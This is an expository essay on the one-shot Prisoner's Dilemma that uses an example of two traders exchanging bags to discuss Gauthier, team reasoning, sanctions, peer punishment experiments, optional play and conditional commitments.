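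Gauthier's argument does not require perfect transparency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but we can often predict what others will do, so we may at least be "translucent". Firms and governments may be easier to read than individuals because they often have to deliberate in public. Newspaper stories about fraud show that *q* is above zero, but not whether *p* is three times as large as *q*.

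The more serious worry is that people gain from faking the signs. A straightforward maximiser who looks like a constrained one gets 3 from every constrained maximiser who would have cooperated with one of her own kind. If enough people learn to do this, *q* rises to equal *p*. Their ratio is then 1, which fails the condition however many constrained maximisers there are. Gauthier therefore needs a reason why the signs are harder to fake than to show honestly.

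If people can read each other well enough, Eve's move depends on what she can see of Adam's character. This makes the game different from the original, in which his disposition has no effect on her. Being trustworthy gets Adam a full bag that he would not otherwise have received. Binmore could accept that cooperative dispositions benefit players in this larger game and still hold that best-reply players defect in the original one.

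Constrained maximisation may not even be the most profitable disposition. The philosopher Peter Danielson studied computer programs that could read one another. He found that a rule he called reciprocal cooperation, which cooperates only when this is necessary to get the other player to cooperate, does as well as constrained maximisation against several kinds of opponent. It does better against someone who always cooperates, getting 3 instead of 2 with the bag payoffs. This is awkward for Gauthier, who wants self-interest to support morality, because the more profitable rule exploits the most generous people.

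### Whether a useful disposition makes an act rational

Eve may have filled her bag because Adam has a reputation for trustworthiness, but Adam still has to pack his own. If she has filled hers, leaving his empty would give him 3 instead of 2. If his disposition to cooperate is so strong that he cannot leave the bag empty, he has in effect bound himself in advance. If he can still choose, Gauthier has to explain why he should act on that disposition after it has already led Eve to cooperate.

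Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that an act is not rational just because it comes from a disposition that was worth acquiring. In his example, two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb to enslave the other, who can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first then threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The second person was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but it seems absurd to say that he should die rather than hand over a coconut.

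Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later argued that carrying out a plan is rational only if doing so leaves a person better off than if he had never adopted it. The threat-ignorer can then give up the coconut, because being dead is worse than never having adopted the plan. Adam should still fill his bag, because he gets 2 by keeping his word and would have got 1 if Eve had thought him untrustworthy.

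This separates the two cases, but it does not remove Parfit's difficulty. When Adam packs his bag, he can get 2 or 3. Gauthier compares the 2 with the 1 Adam would have got if he had been a different kind of person, but Adam can no longer change what kind of person he was. If rational choice concerns only the options still available, he should compare 2 with 3. Gauthier's answer therefore requires a different standard of rationality, even if visible dispositions have already changed the game.

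### The game of Chicken

In later work, Gauthier relied less on dispositions and criticised the best-reply standard directly. He argued that rational people who interact should each do their part to bring about a fair outcome that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one of them better off without making another worse off. His case is strong in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players get 1 each if both make best replies and 2 each if both follow his standard. Both would therefore prefer a world where people reasoned as he recommends.

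The same case is harder to make in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The payoffs are again 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the worst outcome now occurs when neither driver swerves.

| | Eve swerves | Eve drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Adam drives on** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Adam drives on and Eve swerves, each is making a best reply to the other, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. It gives Adam 3 and Eve 1, and it is also Pareto-optimal. Gauthier's standard would presumably require both to swerve and get 2 each, since that is fairer, but Adam would lose 1 by accepting it. Gauthier can therefore no longer recommend his standard on the ground that everyone does better under it than by making best replies.

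Gauthier could point out that the drivers do not know in advance which of them will give way. If each swerves half the time, which is also an equilibrium, they sometimes crash and average only 1.5, which would give both a reason to prefer his standard. But they could do just as well with a convention, such as giving way to the driver on the right. If each is equally likely to be that driver, both average 2 while still making best replies. The advantage of Gauthier's standard in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore does not show that rational people should adopt it in general. He would have to justify it by fairness, or limit it to games in which best replies leave everyone worse off.

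### Asking what we should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a theory of team reasoning, in which each player asks what the two of them should do, rather than what he or she should do given what the other will do. Adam finds the pair of moves that would be best for him and Eve together and then does his part. In the bag exchange, the best pair is two full bags, so he fills his.

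The theory was partly a response to a problem in much easier games. Suppose Adam and Eve each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low and nothing if their choices differ. The best-reply standard does not establish that they should choose High, although this seems obvious. High is Adam's best reply if Eve chooses High, and Low is his best reply if she chooses Low. Eve faces the same problem, so neither can work out what to do without first knowing what the other will do. Colman (2003) argues in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* that conventional theory offers no rational justification for choosing the equilibrium that is better for everyone, although people find the choice compelling. Two people who ask what they should do together avoid this difficulty, because they both get the most when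 both choose High.

This example also shows how team reasoning differs from caring about others. If Adam and Eve each valued the total of both payoffs, each would get 4 if both chose High, 2 if both chose Low, and zero if they chose differently. Both pairs of matching choices would still be equilibria, so their concern for each other would not solve the problem. In the bag exchange, by contrast, an Adam who values both payoffs equally fills his bag without team reasoning.

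A critic who shares Binmore's view of payoffs can object that if Adam fills his bag because he wants what is best for the pair, that wish belongs in his payoffs, and he is playing a different game. A team reasoner would answer that Adam's own preferences have not changed. He would still rather have 3 than 2 as an individual, but he is not choosing as an individual. Binmore would call this inconsistent, but Bacharach and Sugden are changing the standard of rationality, because they reject the assumption that every rational choice must be made by an individual acting alone.

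Adam also has to consider whether Eve will reason the same way. Let *t* be the probability that she does, and suppose that otherwise she leaves an empty bag. If Adam fills his, he gets 2*t* on average. When *t* is below 1/2, this is less than the 1 he would get if both defected. Sugden therefore holds that people have reason to do their part only if they have some assurance that the others will do theirs.

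Bacharach instead allows the team to plan for the possibility that some members will not take part. Each full bag raises the average payoff by 1/2, from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2, so a team that aims for the highest average would want Adam to fill his bag even if Eve was likely not to fill hers. A team that aims to benefit every member could reasonably refuse to ask this of him. The advice Adam gets therefore depends on the team's aim, which the payoff table does not specify.

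The payoff table also does not determine whether Adam should think of himself and Eve as a team. Bacharach treated this mainly as a psychological matter. People may be more likely to see themselves as a group when they have a common interest that neither can secure alone, and less likely when each is tempted to exploit the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both features. Team reasoning explains how filling his bag can be rational if Adam sees the exchange as a joint undertaking, but it does not show that leaving the bag empty is a mistake if he sees Eve only as a stranger he will never meet again.

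## Changing the payoffs with sanctions

A more practical response than arguing about what rational players ought to do is to change the payoff table so that players who make best replies end up exchanging full bags. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any market designed for mutually beneficial exchange must either overcome the dilemma or avoid it. The oldest proposal for overcoming it is to punish people who break their agreements.

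Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone who keeps his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other person will follow, unless both fear a common power that can force them to. Binmore quotes his line that "covenants without the sword are but words." The biologist Garrett Hardin reached a similar conclusion in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), with the example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, while everybody shares the damage from overgrazing, so the herders go on adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin did not expect appeals to conscience to stop them. He recommended either private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines.

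Binmore's argument about the single play is compatible with both proposals, because traders who face a penalty are playing a different game. He also shares some of Hobbes's pessimism. In his 2006 reply to his critics, Binmore assumes that somebody will eventually exploit any loophole in an institution and that others will learn from the example. He cites a survey in which the share of Americans who thought it acceptable to cheat on their taxes rose from 11 to 17 percent in five years. He thinks that if the tax authority stopped auditing, there would soon be too little money for public services.

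### How large a fine has to be

Suppose an inspector opens every bag and fines anyone who left an empty one. With a fine worth 1.5, the table becomes:

| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **Adam defects** | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

With a fine of 1.5 for leaving a bag empty, Adam does better by filling his whether Eve's is full (2 against 1.5) or empty (0 against −0.5). Without the fine, he gained exactly 1 by defecting in either case, so any fine above 1 makes cooperating dominant. Both traders then fill their bags and nobody pays the fine.

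Real inspectors don't catch every defector. If they catch one with probability *q*, a fine of *F* costs him *qF* on average, so *F* must be more than 1/*q* to deter him. If they catch half of all defectors, the fine must be above 2, and if they catch one in ten, above 10. Inspectors also fine honest traders by mistake. If they do this with probability *e*, filling the bag reduces a trader's expected fine by only (*q* − *e*)*F*, which must exceed 1. With *q* at 0.5 and *e* at 0.1, the fine must be above 2.5, and honest traders lose more than 0.25 on average.

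The chance of being caught can also depend on how many other people are cheating. Suppose a town's inspectors can catch ten cheats a month and the fine is 5. If fewer than fifty people cheat, each has more than a one-in-five chance of being caught and would do better to stop. If more than fifty cheat, the fine no longer deters anyone. A town can therefore stay honest or stay corrupt under the same law. Binmore uses this reasoning to explain why harsh penalties do little where crime has become acceptable, as under Prohibition in the United States, since any one person is unlikely to be caught when nearly everybody is guilty.

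### When only a lone defector pays

Now suppose the inspector acts only on complaints, and a trader who has cheated does not dare to complain. The fine of 1.5 then applies only to someone who leaves an empty bag and picks up a full one.

| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **Adam defects** | 1.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Stag Hunt, like the game between two traders who choose between the grim strategy and always defecting. Both players filling their bags is an equilibrium, and so is both leaving them empty. If Adam thinks Eve will fill her bag with probability *p*, he gets 2*p* on average by filling his own and (3 − *F*)*p* + (1 − *p*) by leaving it empty. Filling it is better if *p* exceeds 1/*F*, which is 2/3 when the fine is 1.5. A fine of 4 would lower this threshold to 1/4, but no fine lowers it to zero, so Adam always needs some trust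 in Eve.

Binmore explains why the traders may not be able to build that trust in a Stag Hunt by talking beforehand. Adam wants Eve to fill her bag whatever he plans to do. With the fine at 1.5, her full bag raises his payoff from 0 to 2 if he plans to fill his own, and from 1 to 1.5 if he plans to cheat. He would give her the same assurances in both cases, so she can learn nothing from them. Experts in international relations call this game the Security Dilemma, because two states that would both prefer peace can have the same difficulty convincing each other.

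A fine above 2 makes talk more useful. With a fine of 2.5, a lone defector gets 0.5, which is less than the 1 he would get if both bags were empty. If Adam planned to leave his bag empty, he would then prefer Eve to do the same, so he would have no reason to mislead her.

### Deposits and promised payments

A deposit can replace a fine. Each trader leaves 1.5 with a third person, who returns it if that trader's bag turns out to be full. The payoffs are the same as with a fine of 1.5 on every defection, but nobody has to find the cheat afterwards and make him pay. However, the traders must be able to spare the deposit in advance and must trust the person who holds it.

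The holder could also give a forfeited deposit to the other trader. If Adam cheats Eve, he then ends up with 1.5, and she gets 1.5 instead of nothing. If both cheat, they receive each other's deposits and still get 1. Cooperating remains the dominant strategy.

Adam and Eve could produce the same payoffs without a deposit if each made a binding promise to pay the other 1.5 for a full bag. The two payments would cancel out if both kept to the exchange. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, proved that players who are free to make such promises do not always find a way to cooperate, even if everybody knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

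However, each trader chooses the promise that is best for him. If both have promised 1.5, Adam can do better by promising only 1.1. Eve still fills her bag, because that gives her 1.6 and cheating would give her 1.5, but Adam now gets 2.4. With the bag payoffs, the traders can stop lowering their promises when both reach 1, where each is just willing to fill the bag.

If a trader who cheated while the other cooperated got 3.5 instead of 3, the exchange would break down. Suppose both traders promise each other 1.6 for a full bag, which makes cooperating dominant and gives each of them 2. Adam could instead promise Eve 1.1 for a full bag, plus a large sum if he fills his own. The large sum commits him to leaving his bag empty. Eve still fills hers, since 1.1 is better than the 1 she would get from two empty bags, and Adam ends up with 2.4. Other promises do not remove the problem, because two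 full bags are worth only 4 in total, so at least one trader gets no more than 2 and can gain from such a scheme.

*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds more scope for efficient outcomes when two players take turns making binding offers than when they make them simultaneously.

### Who enforces the penalty

Fines, deposits and binding promises depend on someone else to inspect the bags, hold the money or enforce the contract. Binmore objects to treating these people as outside the game. Police officers and judges are players too, and they will not do their duty in the long run if it conflicts with their incentives. He is concerned less with outright bribery than with bureaucracies gradually coming to serve the bureaucrats.

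Suppose an inspector finds Adam's empty bag. Adam would pay a bribe of up to the amount of the fine to keep the inspector quiet. If the inspector's job is worth 0.5 a month more to him than his next best option, and his discount factor is 0.9, he would lose 4.5 if he were fired. With a fine of 1.5, he does better to refuse the bribe as long as his chance of being exposed is above 1/3. But if inspectors catch only one defector in ten, the fine has to be above 10 to deter defection. Adam could then offer 10, and the inspector would gain by accepting even if he were certain to lose his job. Heavy fines can therefore make up for rare inspections only if inspectors would lose a lot by being caught taking bribes.

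The inspector stays honest because he wants to keep his job, so his honesty is part of an equilibrium in a repeated game. Whoever can dismiss him also needs a reason to do it. Binmore does not think this requires an endless chain of supervisors, because people can watch each other. Those who fail to do their share of the punishing risk disapproval, much as players in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof are punished for failing to punish.

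In a small community, detecting and punishing offenders can take little effort. People see their neighbours every day, and Binmore reports that his neighbours in a small village enjoyed keeping track of him. Penalties can also start small. Anthropologists describe hunter-gatherer groups that first laugh at an offender, then stop talking to him, and expel him only if he persists.

People who deal with each other repeatedly, as in the Antwerp diamond market, can keep a one-time exchange honest by imposing penalties that change its payoffs. This suggests that sanctions should fail when the people involved have no continuing relationships with each other.

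### Punishment among strangers

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested this with 112 students at the University of Zurich. In each period, students in groups of four each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so contributing one earned the group 1.6 but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. Each student earned 32 if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. A student who contributed nothing while the others gave everything earned 44, and one who gave everything while the others gave nothing earned 8. These amounts are evenly spaced, like 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the game is a four-person version of the bag exchange in which players can also contribute part of what they have.

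In some sessions the computer formed new groups at random in every period, and in others the same four people stayed together. All the students played ten periods with punishment and ten without, though the order varied. In the punishment periods, after seeing what each member of their group had contributed, students could assign up to ten points to each of the others. Every point cut the recipient's earnings for that period by 10 percent. The punisher paid one token for one point, two for two, four for three, and up to 30 for ten. Nobody could build a reputation, even in the fixed groups, because the computer listed the other members' contributions in a random order each time.

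The table shows the average contributions, out of 20.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing groups, all periods** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **Changing groups, last period** | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Fixed groups, all periods** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| **Fixed groups, last period** | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, three-quarters of the students in groups whose members changed contributed nothing in the last period. When Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment halfway through a session, contributions rose at once, which suggests that the students expected others to punish. In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of students contributed all their tokens in the last period with punishment.

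The changing groups are the closest to single plays, although the same people could meet again without knowing it. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which nobody met the same person twice, and neither contributions nor punishment differed significantly from those in the changing groups.

The students mostly punished those who contributed less than others in the group. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. At that rate, a person who kept everything while the others gave everything would see their earnings fall from 44 to about 14, when contributing would have earned them 32. On the scale of the bag exchange, this is a fine of about 2.5 for a gain of 1. Students punished for holding back usually gave more in the next period.

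Punishment cost both sides money, so it lowered earnings at first. Changing groups earned more with punishment than without it only in the last two periods, while fixed groups did so from the fourth period on. By the last period, the gain was about 10 percent in changing groups and 20 percent in fixed ones.

### Why anyone would pay to punish

A student who cared only about money would never punish a stranger, because the punisher pays the whole cost and any improvement in the offender's behaviour benefits whoever meets the offender next. Punishing is itself a costly contribution to the common good, so selfish players avoid it for the same reason they avoid contributing in the first place. If everybody is selfish and knows that the others are too, nobody will fear punishment, and the chance to punish should not affect contributions.

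Fehr and Gächter think that anger makes threats of costly punishment credible, because people who are known to get angry can be expected to carry out their threats even when doing so doesn't pay. In a longer version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) recall the petrol shortage of 1979, when American drivers got into fistfights with people who pushed into queues, and somebody shot one of them dead. The attackers can hardly have expected their violence to benefit them in future queues. *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter 2003) also identifies negative emotions towards defectors as the immediate cause of costly punishment.

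Binmore replies that the experiment's results require very little anger. He cites a model by the economist Jakub Steiner in which players are only slightly angry with free riders and punish only the worst one. They share the cost of punishing, so each pays very little. If everyone else contributes, a single free rider is bound to be the worst one, so nobody wants to be the first to stop contributing.

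Suppose three members of a group in the Zurich experiment contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. If each of the three spends one token on one punishment point, the fourth loses 30 percent of his 44 tokens and ends up with 30.8, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. Full cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if each member would give up slightly more than one token, out of earnings of 24, to punish a lone free rider.

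The students in the fixed groups were angrier than that. If three people divided 6.8 points about equally, each paid between two and four tokens. This is still a small sacrifice of the kind Binmore accepts most people will make, though not a negligible one. On either account, the students cared about something besides money. Fehr and Gächter show that a small departure from selfishness can have a large effect if the rules let people act on it. The same people had the same feelings in the periods without punishment, but cooperation collapsed.

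### Sanctions that people impose on each other

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for this kind of enforcement outside the laboratory. *Contracting and the Commons* presents her work as a "third way" between Hardin's two solutions. She studied many places where governments were weak or absent and the people who used a shared resource made their own lasting rules for it. The working-paper version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword* mentions fishers, irrigators and herders who watch each other and penalise those who break their commitments.

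Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied the problem in laboratory experiments where groups shared a resource that overuse would damage. In some groups, members could talk to each other, either once or repeatedly. In others, they could penalise each other but not talk, and in a third set they talked once and could then penalise each other repeatedly. The paper's subtitle, *Self-Governance Is Possible*, is a reply to Hobbes, who thought that people needed an outside power to hold them to their agreements.

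This evidence bears less directly on single plays than the Zurich experiment does. Fehr and Gächter point out that Ostrom and her colleagues kept the same people together for an unknown number of periods and let them build reputations. Punishers could therefore benefit, because the people they punished might treat them better later. People in most villages and fishing grounds also deal with each other repeatedly and know each other's reputations. Communities like these show that people can cooperate without an outside enforcer, but not that they can do so without expecting to meet again.

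Peer punishment doesn't always work, even when people have agreed on what to do. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment with a shared resource whose costs and benefits were nonlinear. Its authors consider this more realistic than the fixed return per token used in Zurich. Punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource, whether or not people could also make informal agreements. These non-binding agreements worked significantly better than punishment.

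Sanctions work less well when people also punish cooperators. Fehr and Gächter's students occasionally assigned points to members who had contributed more than average. A questionnaire suggested that some did so by mistake, some wanted to finish ahead, and some very generous contributors thought that even an above-average contribution was too low. It also suggested that free riders sometimes punished cooperators, either because they expected cooperators to punish them or in revenge for points they had received earlier. In Zurich this was too rare to undo the effect of punishing free riders. Where it is more common, it shrinks the gap between the penalties for cheating and for cooperating, just as an inspector would by fining honest traders. Once that gap falls below 1 on the scale of the bag exchange, defecting again gives the higher payoff.

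## Avoiding the game or changing its rules

Someone has to collect fines and deposits. Traders who can't arrange that may still be able to refuse the exchange or carry it out under different rules. Either way, they are no longer playing the original game, because, as Hauk and Nagel point out, neither player in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma can escape the effects of the other's choice.

### An exchange that either trader can refuse

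Suppose a local dealer will buy either trader's goods at a price worth 1.5 to the owner. Adam and Eve can each go to the forest or stay at home and sell to the dealer. If only one of them goes to the forest, that trader takes the goods home and sells them to the dealer too.

| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects | Eve stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Adam defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
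| **Adam stays out** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

In what philosophers and biologists call an optional Prisoner's Dilemma, players can decline to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Philip Kitcher's example of a baboon that can groom itself instead of relying on a partner who may do the job badly.

If traders can go to a dealer instead, defecting is no longer dominant, because Adam does better by staying out if the other trader defects. Exchanging empty bags is no longer an equilibrium either, since each trader could raise their payoff from 1 to 1.5 by going to the dealer. Both staying out is an equilibrium, so two traders who expect each other to cheat get 1.5 each. Without cooperating, they recover half of what they would lose by both defecting rather than both cooperating. This requires a dealer or another alternative worth more than 1, which the original game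 doesn't contain.

### Who goes to the forest

Let *p* be the probability that Eve fills her bag if she comes. If she stays away, Adam gets 1.5 whatever he decided. If Adam intends to fill his own bag, he gets an average of 2*p* by going to the forest, so he should go only if *p* is above 3/4. If he intends to leave it empty, he gets an average of 1 + 2*p*, so he should go if *p* is above 1/4. When *p* is 0.6, an honest Adam would average 1.2 by going, so he stays at home, while a dishonest Adam would average 2.2, so he goes.

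A better dealer raises *O*, the value of staying out, but doesn't solve this. A cooperator will play only if *p* is above *O*/2, and a defector only if it is above (*O* − 1)/2, so the thresholds stay 1/2 apart whatever *O* is.

If players can leave, cooperators would therefore seem likely to go first. *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* derived a similar prediction in 1984 from the assumption that everyone maximises money, but in the experimental data cooperators left no more often than defectors.

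Orbell and Dawes (1991), in *A “Cognitive Miser” Theory of Cooperators Advantage*, proposed that people guess what a stranger will do from what they intend to do themselves. Cooperators then expect more cooperation than defectors do, so they offer to play more often, and other cooperators are more likely to accept, without anyone having to recognise another person's character.

Such a guess can be reasonable, because a person's own intention is a small piece of evidence about people in general. Suppose Adam initially considers every possible share of cooperators equally likely. Counting himself as one observed cooperator raises his estimate of *p* from 1/2 to 2/3, while counting himself as one observed defector lowers it to 1/3. These changes are too small to reverse the prediction when the dealer pays 1.5, because a cooperator at 2/3 still stays at home and a defector at 1/3 still goes.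 For cooperators to go and defectors to stay away, their estimates must differ by more than 1/2. Under Bonanno's condition, cooperating could be Adam's better choice only if his two estimates also differed by more than 1/2.

Cooperators can earn more than defectors even if some defectors enter, but only if cooperators enter much more often. Suppose half the population are cooperators and they enter 90 percent of the time. If defectors enter 10 percent of the time, cooperators earn 1.635 on average and defectors 1.565. If defectors enter 30 percent of the time, cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors 1.68. With these payoffs, to earn more than defectors, cooperators must be almost six times as likely to enter.

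### What happened when people could refuse

Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, reported laboratory evidence for their theory. When people could decline to play, total earnings were higher, and intending cooperators earned more relative to intending defectors. Orbell and Dawes attributed this to cooperators' greater willingness to play, and found no sign that cooperators could recognise and avoid defectors.

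*Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals* (Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea, 1994) reports an experiment in which some participants could opt out of the game. Participants sat in groups of six and made one anonymous decision about each of the other five. They had just earned $20, which they could double or lose. 108 people had to play, and another 108 could opt out for a payoff of zero. Those who could opt out chose to play in about two-thirds of cases. Cooperation rates ranged from 42 to 52 percent among men and women who had to play, and from 52 to 59 percent among those who chose to. However, the study was designed to compare men and women, and did not test whether the option itself raised cooperation.

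Cooperators also had more reason to enter than they do when they can take the dealer's price. In two of the five payoff tables, T, R, P and S were 3, 2, −1 and −2. A cooperator then needed *p* to be above 1/2 to enter, rather than 3/4 as with the dealer, while a defector still needed 1/4. Among participants with the option to leave, average estimates of the chance that a particular partner would cooperate ranged from 51 to 63 percent. That is high enough for a cooperator to enter in those two games, but too low for one who could get 1.5 from the dealer.

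Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, came close to testing the bag exchange. Two students each received 20 tokens and played once. A student earned 3 points for each token he kept, and both students earned 2 points for each token he contributed. Both earned 80 points if they contributed everything and 60 if they contributed nothing. If one contributed everything and the other nothing, the contributor earned 40 and the other earned 100. Subtracting 40 from each total and dividing by 20 gives the bag payoffs.

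In one version, either student could refuse to play, and each then received 70 points, or 1.5 on the scale of the bags. Half of the students refused. Those who played contributed 22 percent of their tokens on average, the same as students who had to play. Contributions were also 22 percent when refusing gave each student only 61 points.

The students did project their own intentions onto others. In a separate game beforehand, those who cooperated expected 48 percent of the others to cooperate, while those who defected expected 31 percent to. But this gap was small, and cooperators were no more likely to enter than defectors. Willingness to take risks predicted entry much better.

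Nosenzo and Tufano say that the two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the conflicting results. The thresholds are one possible cause, and losses are another. Joint defection cost the players money in the 1994 experiment but earned them 60 points in Nosenzo and Tufano's. Hauk (1999) found that players in repeated dilemmas of fixed length cooperated to avoid a loss but stuck to joint defection when it paid something.

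Even a favourable result would not explain why anyone cooperates after entering. Orbell and colleagues acknowledge that defecting is still the dominant strategy at that point, and that cooperation must come from something else, such as ethical constraints or repetition. Binmore's conclusion about the forest therefore applies to everyone who chooses to enter it.

### Choosing partners

People might do better if they could choose whom to play with. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell let students choose partners they could see but had no record of. The researchers expected the choices to be no better than chance, but they were worse. In one set of sessions, 23 percent of the students who had cooperated most in earlier anonymous rounds were chosen by nobody, compared with 7 percent of those who had never cooperated. In the other set,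 the figures were 21 and 8 percent. Only 27 students were in the most cooperative group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Nosenzo and Tufano cite a study by Belot and colleagues in which people watched clips of a television game show and predicted who would cooperate slightly better than chance. They rated contestants who went on to cooperate as 7 percentage points more likely to do so than the others. Neither result gives much support to Gauthier's argument, which requires people to recognise each other's dispositions fairly reliably.

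A costly entry requirement may separate cooperators from others better than judging people by their appearance does. Nosenzo and Tufano describe another experiment, by Aimone and colleagues, in which people could join groups by giving up some of the return on their private investments. Cooperators were more willing to do this, so they ended up together and contributed more.

Evolutionary models in which people can stay out of the game tend to produce cycles. In a population of defectors, everyone gets 1, so those who stay out and get 1.5 become more common. Once nearly everybody stays out, two cooperators who happen to meet get 2 each and can spread. Defectors then exploit them, and the cycle begins again. With the bag payoffs, cooperation's return depends on luck, because defectors earn 1 more than cooperators from every partner who turns up. Cooperators can therefore gain ground only while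 defectors happen to be nearly absent.

Staying out can help more in larger groups. Suppose members' contributions are tripled and shared equally. In a group of five, each token returns 0.6 tokens to its contributor, but if three members stay away, it returns 1.5. The two who remain each gain by contributing, so they are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Opening the bags before the deal is final

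The traders could also meet at the dealer's shop, open both bags on the counter, and let either person cancel. If Adam fills his bag, he gets 2 when Eve's is full and 1.5 when hers is empty, because he cancels. If he leaves his empty, he gets 1.5 either way. Filling it is therefore never worse, and it is better when Eve's is full. Neither trader can now get the 3 that made cheating attractive.

Nosenzo and Tufano tested this rule too, with cancellation worth 61 points to each student. Average contributions rose to 47 percent of the tokens, which is more than selfishness predicts. Unlike the traders, the students could contribute part of what they had, so one could undercut the other. If one put in all 20 tokens, the other could put in 11 and earn 89 points, leaving the first with 62. Someone who cared only about points would accept 62 rather than cancel for 61. Selfish players who anticipate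 this contribute at most two tokens each. In the experiment, students who had contributed more than their partner cancelled 80 percent of the time, which Nosenzo and Tufano interpret as retaliation.

The right to cancel made students offer much more, but they lost most of the potential gain by using it. At least one student cancelled in 76 percent of the pairs, which left both with 61 points. Even if every other pair had contributed everything, average earnings could not have exceeded about 66 points, compared with about 64 in the version without the right to cancel.

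### Splitting the exchange

Where inspection is impossible, the traders can reduce what is at stake at any one time. They could exchange their goods in twenty equal parcels and see the result of each before sending the next. Each parcel would have payoffs of 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. A trader who cheats on the last parcel gains 0.05. If both stop cooperating after any cheating, a trader who cheats on the nineteenth gains 0.05 but loses the same amount on the twentieth, and one who cheats earlier loses more than he or she gains.

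The traders now have a repeated game with a known last round, so cooperation between purely self-interested players still unravels. But a dislike of cheating worth more than 0.05 is now enough to keep Adam honest, whereas in the original exchange it had to be worth more than 1. If both traders know that they share this dislike, they can complete the whole exchange. They should still be careful near the end, because cooperation tends to crumble in a final period that players know about in advance, though it rarely disappears. Holt, Johnson and Schmidtz (2015) call this a robust finding in *Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*.

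In theory, the traders can avoid having a last parcel by making each one smaller than the one before. If every parcel is at least half the size of the previous one, the remaining exchanges are always worth at least as much as the gain from cheating now. This is the same 1/2 threshold as for the grim strategy, except that later exchanges are worth less because the parcels shrink, rather than because the traders are impatient. But real goods have a smallest unit, so there must eventually be a last parcel.

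Splitting an exchange into several smaller ones requires goods that can be divided and a partner who returns. It makes cooperation easier by creating later rounds, which Binmore says a single play lacks.

### Letting one trader go first

Suppose Adam leaves his bag first and Eve looks inside before packing hers. With the payoffs in the table, she leaves hers empty whatever she finds. Adam can work this out, so he leaves an empty bag too. Eve now has more strategies, including one that copies Adam's move, but the only equilibrium still gives each of them 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that adding conditional strategies can leave the dilemma in place, as it does here.

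Going in turn does help if Eve would rather return a favour than exploit it, and Adam should fill his bag if he thinks the probability of this is above 1/2. In the game that Nosenzo and Tufano's students played beforehand, a first mover who defected ended the game with 50 points for each player. If he cooperated, the second mover could give both of them 70, or take 85 and leave him with 35. Of the 382 students, 42 percent said they would return cooperation. A first mover needed a 3/7 chance of returned cooperation, or about 43 percent, to break even, so cooperating with a random partner would have earned him a fraction of a point less on average than defecting.

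The 42 percent were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma by Binmore's definition, assuming their answers reflected their preferences. If both traders have these preferences, their simultaneous exchange is a Stag Hunt, and taking turns removes the need for trust because the second trader can see a full bag before filling another. Taking turns lets people act on preferences they already have, but it doesn't help two traders who would exploit each other.

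### Conditional commitments

Eve could solve Adam's problem by committing herself, before he moves, to copy whatever he does. He would then get 2 if he filled his bag and 1 if he left it empty. When neither trader goes first, both can sign the same promise with someone who can enforce it: "I will fill my bag if the other trader has also signed this." If only one signs, the promise has no effect, and both leave empty bags.

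| | Eve signs | Eve does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam signs** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Adam does not sign** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Adam loses nothing by signing if Eve refuses, and he gains 1 by signing if she signs, so it is an equilibrium for both to sign. It is also an equilibrium for neither to sign, but a fragile one, because either trader could switch to signing without losing anything.

The condition protects Adam from the risk in an ordinary binding promise, which would leave him with 0 if Eve cheated. If both traders instead promised only to do whatever the other did, they could keep their promises by exchanging either two full bags or two empty ones. A condition about signatures avoids this circularity because the enforcer can check whether both people have signed before anyone packs a bag.

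Adam signs because signing is a best reply, so the agreement relies on the kind of reasoning Binmore defends. Once both have signed, neither is free to leave an empty bag. Without an enforcer, each could leave the bag empty and would again gain 1 by doing so.

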